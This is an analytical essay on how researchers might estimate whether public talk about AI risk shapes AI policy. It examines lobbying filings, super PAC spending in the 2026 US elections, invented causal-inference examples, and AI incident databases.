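One filing shows why nobody can say how much of this money was spent on AI. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier examined a filing from the last quarter of 2024, when Microsoft paid $60,000 to a Washington firm called West Front Strategies. The firm named three lobbyists. The first issue area it listed covered AI, cloud computing, privacy, emerging technologies, supply chain security, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and proposals on government surveillance. The second covered competition policy,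 and the third covered two patent bills.

A keyword search would count this filing as three lobbyists, three lobbyist–client pairs, one client and $60,000. Some trackers split the money instead, including the one behind Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, which divides each filing's amount evenly among its issues. Splitting the Microsoft filing evenly among its three areas gives $20,000 to the area that includes AI, while splitting it evenly among its ten items gives AI $6,000. Both figures are arbitrary, because the lobbyists may have spent most of the quarter on patents or most of it on AI.

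Even an exact figure for AI lobbying wouldn't show how much was spent on AI safety, because the words "artificial intelligence" could refer to safety tests, copyright, exports or the sale of Microsoft's products to the government. The firm named no AI bill, so there is no basis for assigning any of the $60,000 to one. It also didn't have to say whether Microsoft supported or opposed anything.

More detailed filings show which measures a company lobbied on, but not always how much it spent on each. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 covers AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. It doesn't break down the $2.11 million total by measure.

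Organisations that lobby on AI also want different policies. Some AI companies favour more oversight, according to POGO, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In Illinois, as Munis reported, OpenAI backed a bill to shield AI developers from liability for disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would require developers to publish safety plans. Adding the two companies' spending together would combine opposing efforts. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount Bloomberg Government compares to Nvidia's.

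Some of what counts as AI lobbying isn't about rules. Coretsu, a startup that provides AI tools for government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko. That was more than either Anthropic or OpenAI paid outside firms.

### When keywords mislead

Narrower search terms can produce worse matches for lobbying on AI safety. cainhillier found that "safety" matched both filings on protecting children from harmful content and filings on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and a technology company may well lobby on both. "Preemption", the overriding of state laws by federal law, was an even worse search term. Nearly all its matches before mid-2025, when federal preemption of state AI laws became prominent, concerned financial institutions. Counting the word would therefore overstate earlier lobbying on AI preemption.

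Searches also miss relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that some filers who wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying about data centres. A filing that listed only the Kids Online Safety Act would turn up in a search for "safety" but not in one for "artificial intelligence", even if the lobbyist cared only about the act's AI provisions.

Researchers can estimate the size of these errors by reading a random sample of filings. If 1,000 filings match "safety" and 30 of a random 100 concern AI safety, the best estimate is 300 filings, plus or minus about 90. A second sample, from the filings that didn't match, would show how many the search missed. Researchers need to draw both samples separately for each year. If most uses of "preemption" concerned banks in 2024 and AI in 2026, a single correction for the whole period would hide most of the growth in lobbying on AI preemption.

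### Influence outside the filings

The 20 percent rule leaves out some of the people with the best access. A chief executive can meet a dozen senators in a week without qualifying as a lobbyist. The company may include the cost in its total, but it doesn't have to list the meetings. In May 2023, Senator Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for private meetings, which would not appear individually in any filing.

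Companies can also pay for advice without paying for lobbying. TurbineOne, which makes AI for the military, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to present its case on AI. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees stay private, as Bloomberg Government reported. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments, but the group did not plan to lobby, according to Axios.

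Trade groups file lobbying reports, but these don't show which member wanted what. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbying expenses rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. Members must report the part of their dues that pays for lobbying as their own expense, according to Crowell & Moring's *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010), so adding a trade group's spending to its members' counts some money twice. Munis describes $20 million in early 2026 as spending by 11 companies, but Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives that total for the companies and their trade associations combined.

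Much AI policy now comes out of committees, consultations and comment periods, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The Disclosure Act doesn't treat comments on the record of a public proceeding as lobbying. In an energy policy example from Tanglis and O’Grady, a consulting firm led by a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents the Data Center Coalition in rule-making discussions at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. Lobbying data would not capture this work. Written comments to federal agencies are usually public, so researchers can at least collect those separately.

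Lobbying records also leave out advertising to the public. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Build American AI, a group affiliated with a political committee funded by AI investors, announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. That is more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in their record quarter. Election spending appears in separate records.

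People who want stricter AI rules also have influence that lobbying filings don't record. Groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights do lobby, but they typically spend low six-figure sums, while a large defence firm may spend millions in a year, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. In Tanglis and O'Grady's data, unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for only 18 percent of lobbyist–client pairs in 2025. But philanthropists pay for research institutes that advise officials, and for fellowships that place AI specialists in government. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Neither the grants for such fellowships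 nor the fellows' work, such as helping a senator's staff draft a bill, counts as lobbying, so the filings don't include them. The filings also leave out companies' grants to think tanks.

This kind of funding can confound a study of whether talk about AI risk changed policy. One donor might pay for both a public warning about AI and the fellow who works on the bill, and lobbying filings would not show the connection.

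### State and European registers

States have passed most US AI laws, and they keep their own lobbying registers. In New York, lobbyists report every two months and identify the bills they worked on and the officials or public bodies they lobbied. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on safety plans for advanced AI models, in June 2025. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its registered lobbying therefore can't explain the legislature's vote, though it could have influenced the governor, who had not yet signed the bill.

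California requires companies that employ lobbyists to file every quarter and to list the bills they lobbied on, so researchers can find the companies that lobbied on a particular AI bill without searching for the word "AI". As in federal filings, though, companies don't divide their spending by bill or say which side they took. Legislative committees' published bill analyses usually list supporters and opponents, which partly makes up for the missing positions.

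The European Union's Transparency Register covers more kinds of organisation than US lobbying filings do, including think tanks, charities and academic bodies that try to influence EU policy. Those that don't represent commercial interests must declare their main sources of funding, so the register would show some of the philanthropic money that US filings omit. Commissioners and senior officials also publish the dates and subjects of their meetings with lobbyists, which would let a researcher compare the timing of meetings and public warnings.

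European spending figures are much less precise. Companies estimate their lobbying costs for a whole year and report only the band the total falls into, so spending can rise considerably without changing the register entry, and nobody can link it to talk about AI risk in a particular month. US figures are quarterly dollar totals and use a different definition of lobbying, so comparing a company's figures in Brussels and Washington doesn't show where it lobbied harder.

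## Does adding lobbying and election money as controls solve the problem?

Even if the lobbying records had none of these gaps, adding lobbying and election spending to the regression of policy on talk might not improve the estimate. It would depend on why people spent the money. They may have also paid for the talk, or they may have been reacting to it or to a bill that was already moving.

### Why the reason for the spending matters

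Some people who publicly warn about AI risk also give money to political groups, which makes the money a confounder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He also gave $1 million to Public First, a political committee that supports stricter AI rules, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles official election filings. If such rules pass, donations like his may have helped, and the researcher should control for them because a simple comparison would credit their effect to the warnings.

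There is good evidence that donors get access to officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. The request described the members either as donors or simply as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the members were described as donors. The descriptions were randomly assigned, so donors' habit of approaching friendly offices can't explain the difference. But the experiment measured access, not votes, and what donors gain from access may depend on how closely the public is watching.

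When public alarm leads companies to hire lobbyists, lobbying is a mediator. That makes it a bad control, meaning a variable that the suspected cause affects. Holding it fixed distorts the estimate of alarm's effect on policy.

Spending can also respond to a bill's chances, because a company has much more reason to fight a bill that has the votes to pass than one that will die in committee. Lobbying continues after a bill is signed, since agencies still have to write and enforce rules. *Ex Post Lobbying* (You 2017) found that a large share of US lobbying on bills takes place after they become law. A control that covers a whole year's lobbying may therefore include much spending that came too late to affect the vote.

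### When talk provokes counter-lobbying

An invented example shows how much the choice of control can matter. Talk and lobbying are both on the standard scale used earlier. Each unit of talk raises policy activity directly by 0.3, but also provokes 0.6 units of lobbying against regulation. Each unit of that lobbying lowers policy activity by 0.4. The total effect of talk is

0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06.

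If nothing else affects both talk and policy, a regression on talk alone gives 0.06, which is the effect of more talk on policy when companies respond as they usually do. A regression that includes lobbying gives 0.3, which is the effect if talk increased but lobbying did not increase. A campaigner deciding whether to publish a warning needs the first number, because she can't stop companies from responding. The second might interest someone designing limits on lobbying. A researcher who reports 0.3 as "the effect of talk" overstates the total effect by a factor of five.

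Now suppose the lobbying comes first. Companies lobby against rules for their own reasons, and each unit of lobbying leads critics to produce 0.6 units of talk about the dangers of unregulated AI. Talk and lobbying affect policy as before. The two regressions again give 0.06 and 0.3, but now 0.3 is the total effect of talk. The 0.06 is wrong because it also includes the effect of the lobbying that prompted the talk. All the correlations among talk, lobbying and policy are the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell the cases apart from these data and needs to know what the companies were reacting to.

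Controlling for lobbying can also mislead if companies lobby harder against bills that are likely to pass. Suppose talk provokes lobbying, as in the original example, but companies also respond to private vote counts that the researcher doesn't know. A one-unit improvement in a bill's prospects raises both lobbying and policy activity by 0.5, and prospects are unrelated to talk. The regression on talk alone still gives 0.06. Adding lobbying now gives 0.07 for talk and −0.01 for lobbying, because companies lobbied hardest against the bills with the best prospects. The researcher would probably conclude that lobbying hardly matters, even though it cancels four-fifths of talk's direct effect.

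| How lobbying and talk are connected | Estimate without lobbying | Estimate with lobbying | True total effect of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk provokes lobbying | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Lobbying provokes talk | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Talk provokes lobbying, and so do a bill's hidden prospects | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over about four years for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), one of the best-known studies of lobbying. On most of the issues policy didn't change, and the side with more resources had only a slight advantage. They attribute this partly to rich and poor groups often ending up on the same side. They also point out that existing policy reflects earlier fights, which wealthy interests may have won. Money could therefore have a substantial effect even if it correlates only weakly with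 results. The correlation could also be weak because companies spend most when they are in danger of losing, or because each side matches the other's spending.

### The AI money in the 2026 elections

The November 2026 US elections show how donors' choice of targets can mislead a study. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. Its main donors are the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First formed in response and gets most of its money from Anthropic, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

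After the election, a report carried by NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million, a figure that came from Public First itself. The totals are lower in official filings, where super PACs must report what they spend for or against named federal candidates. Citation Needed's total for the Leading the Future network is $37.3 million. According to Transformer, Public First's Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $18.5 million and its Republican arm spent $7.9 million (*Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026), for a total of $26.4 million.

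| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total in NDTV Profit's report | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Most spent on one candidate | $8.2 million, against Alex Bores | $15.0 million, for Alex Bores |

Public First therefore spent more than Leading the Future according to the published totals, but less according to the filings. The totals may include spending outside federal races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. They may also include gifts to other groups. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing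 Graham, who lost*. But these sums explain only a small part of the gaps between the totals and the filings, and Public First's gap is nearly $37 million. A researcher who controlled for the difference in spending between the two sides could get its sign wrong, depending on which source they used.

### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but this gap doesn't show that Leading the Future's money worked better. NDTV Profit reported that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A WIRED analysis, summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, found that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost and that most of its money went to expected winners.

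The choice of seats could account for the whole difference. Suppose that candidates in safe seats win 97 percent of the time and candidates in competitive seats win 40 percent of the time, whatever anyone spends. A group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in competitive ones should expect 42 wins. A group that backs 6 in safe seats and 11 in competitive ones should expect about 10. These records are almost the same as those of the real networks.

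Counting wins in November is also a poor test of what the money did, because both sides spent mostly on primaries. By CNBC's count of filings up to 20 October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $26 million on primaries and $8 million on general elections. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $32.1 million on primaries and $6.9 million on general elections, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A November win counts the same whether a network helped the candidate through a close primary, where its money may have mattered a great deal, or backed the favourite, where it may have done nothing.

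The national swing to the Democrats also affected the results. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. One of the Republicans it supported, Aaron Flint, lost in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called reliably Republican. His defeat is weak evidence that AI money backfired, because other Republicans in apparently safe places also lost.

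Even a win that the money caused might not affect policy. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's spending, called for federal guardrails on AI after the election. Byron Donalds, whom the network supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. A network can also lose many races and still block a law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which means 41 senators can stop most bills. To measure the money's influence, a researcher would have to compare what members of Congress did on AI with what they would have done without it.

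### The law came before the money: Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched, so the network's money can't explain that vote. But the law helps explain the network's later spending against Bores. In November, Leading the Future got involved in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan, where he was running, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, reported its first spending against him on 10 December. He was the only candidate the network opposed in the whole election. The ads attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and donations from its employees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. A researcher who classified election spending by the content of the ads would probably not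 count these as AI spending.

If a study ranked legislators by how much AI money was spent against them, Bores would come first, and he had also done more for AI regulation than almost anyone else on the list. A reader who took that correlation as causal would conclude that attack ads lead to AI laws.

The attacks also brought in money from the other side. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, reported its first spending for Bores on 17 February, ten weeks after Think Big's first ads, according to Transformer's tracker. By 10 June, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) showed $6.5 million spent against him, and the same form from Jobs and Democracy PAC showed $3.9 million spent for him. The final totals were $8.2 million against and $15.0 million for. Public First therefore reported about three-quarters of its support after 10 June, less than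 two weeks before the vote.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 percent to 39. That margin can't show whether either network changed the result, because many other things could have affected it. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks had made the race a national story and won him sympathetic coverage, which may have helped him. Independent polls had him nine points behind in April and no more than four behind in May, before most of Public First's money arrived. Lasher had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, who held the seat. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent at least $10 million to help Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

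Lasher's win wasn't clearly a win for Leading the Future's policies either. He promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

Controlling for election money would not help a researcher tell whether talk about AI risk led the legislature to pass the RAISE Act, because the money came later. Some of it was a reaction to the law, and it then led to more talk as journalists covered the fight. If the researcher combined a year of talk, money and policy for each state, the data for New York would include all three but not the order in which they happened.

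### How money can work without anyone spending it

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. As The Argument described it, politicians who opposed cryptocurrency could expect Fairshake to run ads against them or for their opponents. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. If that deters other politicians from opposing the industry, the group doesn't have to spend anything on them.

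The threat appeared well before most of the spending. Leading the Future says it raised over $125 million in 2025, although its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists receipts of only $50.3 million for its main committee. By the end of that year, Think Big had spent $118,350 on races, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026), and the Republican arm had spent $243,525, according to Transformer's entries. A control for money spent would therefore be close to zero for 2025, even though every member of Congress could read about the $125 million. In mid-2026, after Bores had lost, the main committee still had $31.5 million in hand, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

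Deterrence can hide the effect of political spending. Suppose ten legislators each plan to introduce an AI bill. An industry group spends $8 million attacking one of them, who goes ahead anyway, and the other nine quietly drop their bills. The records show one legislator with $8 million of hostile spending and one bill, and nine with no spending and no bills. Spending appears to go with more regulation, even though the threat of it stopped nine of the ten bills. Adding spending as a control doesn't correct this, because the spending data cover only the attack on one legislator and miss the threat that reached all ten.

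Whether this happened with AI is unclear. Bores said his opponents wanted to make people "afraid to stand up to them" and had failed (WYSU, 2026), but a defeated candidate has reasons to say so. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit's source that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. The cryptocurrency industry's record also looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the industry spent another $64 million against Brown in 2026 and he won.

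Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing legislators who are running again with those who are retiring and so have little to fear from election spending. If AI bills fell after August 2025 as a share of all bills from those running again, but not from those retiring, that would suggest that the threat of spending deterred legislators. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They may not have, because legislators running again also have more reason to respond to voters' worries about AI.

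### What researchers can do with the money data

The most useful step is to control only for money spent before the talk being studied. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, so nearly all the lobbying in that year's first-quarter filings came before it. A study of the letter's effect could control for that quarter's lobbying and leave out later quarters, when companies may have been reacting to the letter. Some of the first-quarter lobbying was probably a response to earlier talk, which followed the release of ChatGPT, so the estimate would show what the letter added to that talk.

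Lobbying filings are quarterly, so they can't show whether spending came before or after a warning published mid-quarter. Election spending is easier to date, because super PACs must report large expenditures within a day or two. But the threat of that spending can influence politicians before any money is spent, so a study that includes election money should also record when each group announced its plans and its funds.

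Researchers should also record which side the money supported. In the Bores race, the two networks' spending comes to $23 million in total, or $7 million net in his favour. Neither number is a good control, since a dollar for a candidate may not cancel a dollar against him, so researchers should enter the two amounts separately. Similarly, they should sort lobbying money by the position each organisation took on a particular bill, using its public letters and the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

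Where possible, a researcher should code each network's position on each main provision of a bill rather than infer it from the network's name. Suppose a federal bill required safety tests for advanced models but overrode state AI laws. Leading the Future might support the bill because it overrides state laws, while Public First might support the tests but oppose the override. Coding one network as against regulation and the other as for it would misrepresent their positions on this bill.

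A study should report its estimate with and without controls for lobbying and election money, and state the assumptions behind each. If the money came before the talk, the estimate that controls for it is usually the better guide to talk's total effect. If the money was a response to the talk, the estimate without that control is better, provided that the study has dealt with the other confounders. The difference between the two estimates measures how much of the effect runs through lobbying, but only if no hidden factor affects both lobbying and policy. In the example with hidden vote counts, the difference was almost zero even though lobbying had a large effect. If the two estimates are similar, researchers should therefore check whether companies spent most on the bills they expected to pass. They could interview lobbyists and committee staff, or compare spending with vote counts that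 leaked at the time.

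## Are incidents and new models a rival explanation, or part of how talk works?

AI incidents and new models could prompt officials to act even if nobody campaigned about AI, which would make them a rival explanation for new laws. But talk about AI risk may also affect which harms people notice and what officials do about them. In that case, talk would affect policy partly through incidents.

### Focusing events

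The usual theory of how incidents affect policy comes from studies of disasters. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three things develop largely independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political situation, such as who holds office. Major change becomes likely when all three line up, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open a window, but the window soon closes, so advocates with a finished proposal have an advantage over those who start drafting afterwards. Kingdon also thought that a disaster seldom put a subject on the agenda by itself, and that it often had to confirm a worry people already had.

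In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm could follow, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. A slower crisis, such as COVID-19, can dominate a legislature's agenda without meeting this definition.

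Oil spill law shows why preparation matters. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill explains much of the timing, but Congress had years of earlier bills to draw on.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. An incident therefore causes much of the talk that follows it, and that talk may be how the incident changes policy.

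Many incidents don't change policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's approach has difficulty explaining why policy often stays the same for long periods. One explanation, from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, is that a "policy monopoly" can control both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. If so, five similar incidents might have no effect and a sixth might lead to a law because the monopoly had broken down, so an average effect per incident would not describe any of the six.

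AI fits Birkland's definition unevenly. A new model isn't in itself a harm, and its developer knows about it well before the public does, which complicates causal inference. When everyone learns of an event at once, nobody can have campaigned on advance knowledge of it, so a researcher can treat earlier talk as separate from the event. Before a model release, though, the developer and anyone it has briefed may already be talking about it.

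### When an incident causes both the talk and the law

In the simplest case, an incident is a confounder. Suppose an AI system in a hospital misreads hundreds of scans, newspapers write about the dangers of medical AI, and the state health department bans the product. If the hospital reported the error directly to the department, the ban might have followed without any articles, but a researcher who simply compared coverage with policy would attribute the ban to the coverage.

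To isolate the effect of talk, a researcher would compare places that faced the same incident but heard different amounts of talk about it. This condition is hard to meet. If an AI error harms patients at an Ohio hospital, Ohio newspapers will cover it more and Ohio officials will worry about it more, because the patients were Ohio residents. Comparing Ohio with other states would then mix the effect of the extra coverage with the effect of greater exposure to the harm.

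The department's emails would also help, by showing whether it had begun drafting the ban before the first article appeared.

### When talk leads people to report incidents

Talk can also lead people to notice harms that would otherwise go unrecorded. After a run of articles about cloned voices, someone who lost money to a strange phone call may realise that the caller was a machine and go to the police. If the police then brief legislators, who pass a law on voice cloning, reports to the police are a mediator between the talk and the law, because the talk led to legislators learning of a real fraud.

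A researcher who controls for recorded incidents in this situation can get the sign of talk's effect wrong. Suppose real incidents and talk have nothing to do with each other. One unit of talk raises policy activity by 0.3, and one unit of real incidents raises it by 0.5. The researcher sees only the record, in which talk adds as many entries as real incidents do:

record = incidents + talk.

Real incidents are therefore the record minus talk, and policy activity is

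0.3 × talk + 0.5 × (record − talk) = −0.2 × talk + 0.5 × record.

The regression gives −0.2 for talk, so the researcher would conclude that warnings held policy back. Without the record as a control, it would have given the correct 0.3. But if real incidents also prompt talk, a regression that leaves out the record fails to account for them, and both estimates are wrong.

The dates of incidents offer a partial test. A wave of talk in 2023 can't have caused a harm in 2019, so if a database gains more entries about old harms after talk increases, the increase comes from reporting. Comparing old and new harms could show roughly how much of the database's growth reflects attention, if people are about as likely to report an old harm as a new one.

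### Incident databases and the news

Most counts of AI incidents come from two public sources, and both depend heavily on journalists. One of them, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of harms and near-harms from AI systems. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that those reports come mainly from trade and news media. The database has no investigators like those who examine aviation accidents.

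The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with aviation, where US law requires the industry to report incidents. A near-collision between two aircraft therefore goes into the record even if no reporter hears of it, while an AI error that nobody writes about usually stays out of the database.

There are about four reports per incident, so counting incidents instead of articles removes some of the influence of talk. A scandal with 50 articles then counts once, but an incident still needs at least one report to enter the AI Incident Database. The database's editors have also added rules over time for accepting or rejecting reports, because people still disagree about what counts as AI. The same event could therefore have a different chance of inclusion in different years.

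The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other main source. Its monitor uses software to detect incidents and hazards in news articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A company called Event Registry collects the articles and groups those about the same event. The overview reports over 150,000 articles a day, while OECD staff elsewhere describe 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day. A researcher would need to know whether the volume had changed, because a wider search finds more incidents even if the number of harms stays the same.

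The method for counting incidents has changed too. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a procedure used only for incidents before November 2024, so a jump in the count around that date may not reflect any change in AI. The same page describes how to score an article's tone from its first five sentences. If a researcher took both the measure of alarm and the count of incidents from this feed, any change in the feed would move both and produce a correlation between them.

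Dividing incidents by all AI news can reverse the trend. The OECD says that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of AI news. For example, if incidents rose from 100 to 150 a month while all AI news events rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the count would rise by half but the share would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent. The share is the better measure if journalists now cover every side of AI more thoroughly, but the count is better if most of the extra news is about stock prices and product launches, which doesn't affect how many harms get reported.

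Shares also mislead when researchers compare kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or rise and fall. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, a surge of stories about child safety lowers the share for privacy even if the number of privacy incidents stays the same.

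Compulsory reports depend less on news coverage. Since 2021, for instance, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. But these reports begin only when the requirement takes effect. If a researcher added them to a general count of incidents, the policy itself would make incidents appear to rise, which is another form of reverse causation.

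### When earlier talk decides what an incident does

Talk may matter most before an incident, by giving officials a way to understand it and a bill to reach for. In that case talk and the incident interact, which means that the effect of each depends on the other. These invented chances of a law show how large the difference could be:

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier talk** | 1% | 5% |
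| **Earlier talk** | 3% | 25% |

The chance is 1 percent with neither earlier talk nor an incident, 3 percent with talk alone, 5 percent with an incident alone and 25 percent with both. Talk therefore adds 2 percentage points when there is no incident and 20 when there is one. If the two effects simply added up, having both would bring the chance to 7 percent, so the other 18 points come from the combination.

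The question of what share of a law is due to talk and what share to the incident has no good answer here. Suppose 100 legislatures had both, and 25 of them passed a law. Without the talk, about 5 would have passed one, so 20 of the laws depended on talk. Without the incident, about 3 would have, so 22 depended on the incident. These figures add up to 42, more than the 25 laws passed, because at least 17 of the laws needed both, assuming that neither talk nor an incident ever prevents a law. So a campaigner who credits talk for 80 percent of the laws and a sceptic who credits the incident for 88 percent can both be right.

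The average effect of talk also depends on how often incidents happen. If one legislature in ten faces an incident, talk adds 2 + 18 × 0.1 = 3.8 points on average. If half do, it adds 11. Studies of a quiet year and a bad year could therefore report very different effects and both be correct. A warning that seems to have achieved nothing by the end of a quiet year may still have changed how officials will respond to the next incident.

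### Splitting the effect into paths

Talk may also make it more likely that officials hear of an incident at all. Let the chance that a legislature learns of a serious incident be 10 percent without talk and 30 percent with it, and keep the chances of a law from the table. The average chance of a law is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 percent without talk, and

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 25 = 9.6 percent with it.

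The total effect of talk is 8.2 points. Mediation analysis is meant to estimate how much of that runs through incidents. It splits a total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through a chosen mediator (here, incidents), and a direct effect, which covers every other path.

*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) defines the indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the cause is held fixed and the mediator moves from the level it would have without the cause to the level it would have with it. In the example, talk makes knowledge of an incident 20 points more common. If talk is otherwise absent, each known incident adds 4 points to the chance of a law, so the indirect effect is 0.8 points. If talk is present, each adds 22 points, so the indirect effect is 4.4 points. The share of talk's effect that runs through incidents is therefore 10 percent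 with talk held absent and 54 percent with talk held present.

The gap comes from the interaction. VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, divides the total into four parts, so that nobody has to choose between the two answers:

| Part of talk's effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, if officials knew of no incident | 3 − 1 | 2.0 |
| Talk combined with incidents officials would have heard of anyway | 18 × 0.1 | 1.8 |
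| Talk combined with incidents officials heard of because of the talk | 18 × 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Incidents officials heard of because of the talk, with no help from it afterwards | 4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 8.2 |

The calculation is easy because the example supplies every probability. To estimate these probabilities from data, a researcher has to assume what Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. First, after accounting for what legislatures were like beforehand, those that hear more talk must not otherwise differ from those that hear less. Second, among legislatures with the same background and the same amount of talk, chance must determine which ones learn of an incident.

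Even a perfect experiment can't rule out traits that affect both the supposed link in a causal chain and the outcome. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, who randomly assigned people to read news about a white or a Latino immigrant, then measured their anxiety and their views on immigration. Random assignment made the groups of readers comparable. But people who are fearful by temperament may both become more anxious and be more opposed to immigration, which would make anxiety look like the link between the story and the opinion even if it wasn't. Expert technology staff in a legislature pose the same problem, because they both spot AI incidents and know how to write an AI bill. Researchers can measure some of these traits, but they can't prove from any data that they have found them all.

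If talk provokes companies to lobby, and the lobbyists persuade officials both to ignore an incident and to drop a bill, lobbying is a confounder that talk produced. Standard mediation analysis can control only for things that talk didn't affect, so even perfect data on lobbying would not be enough to solve the problem.

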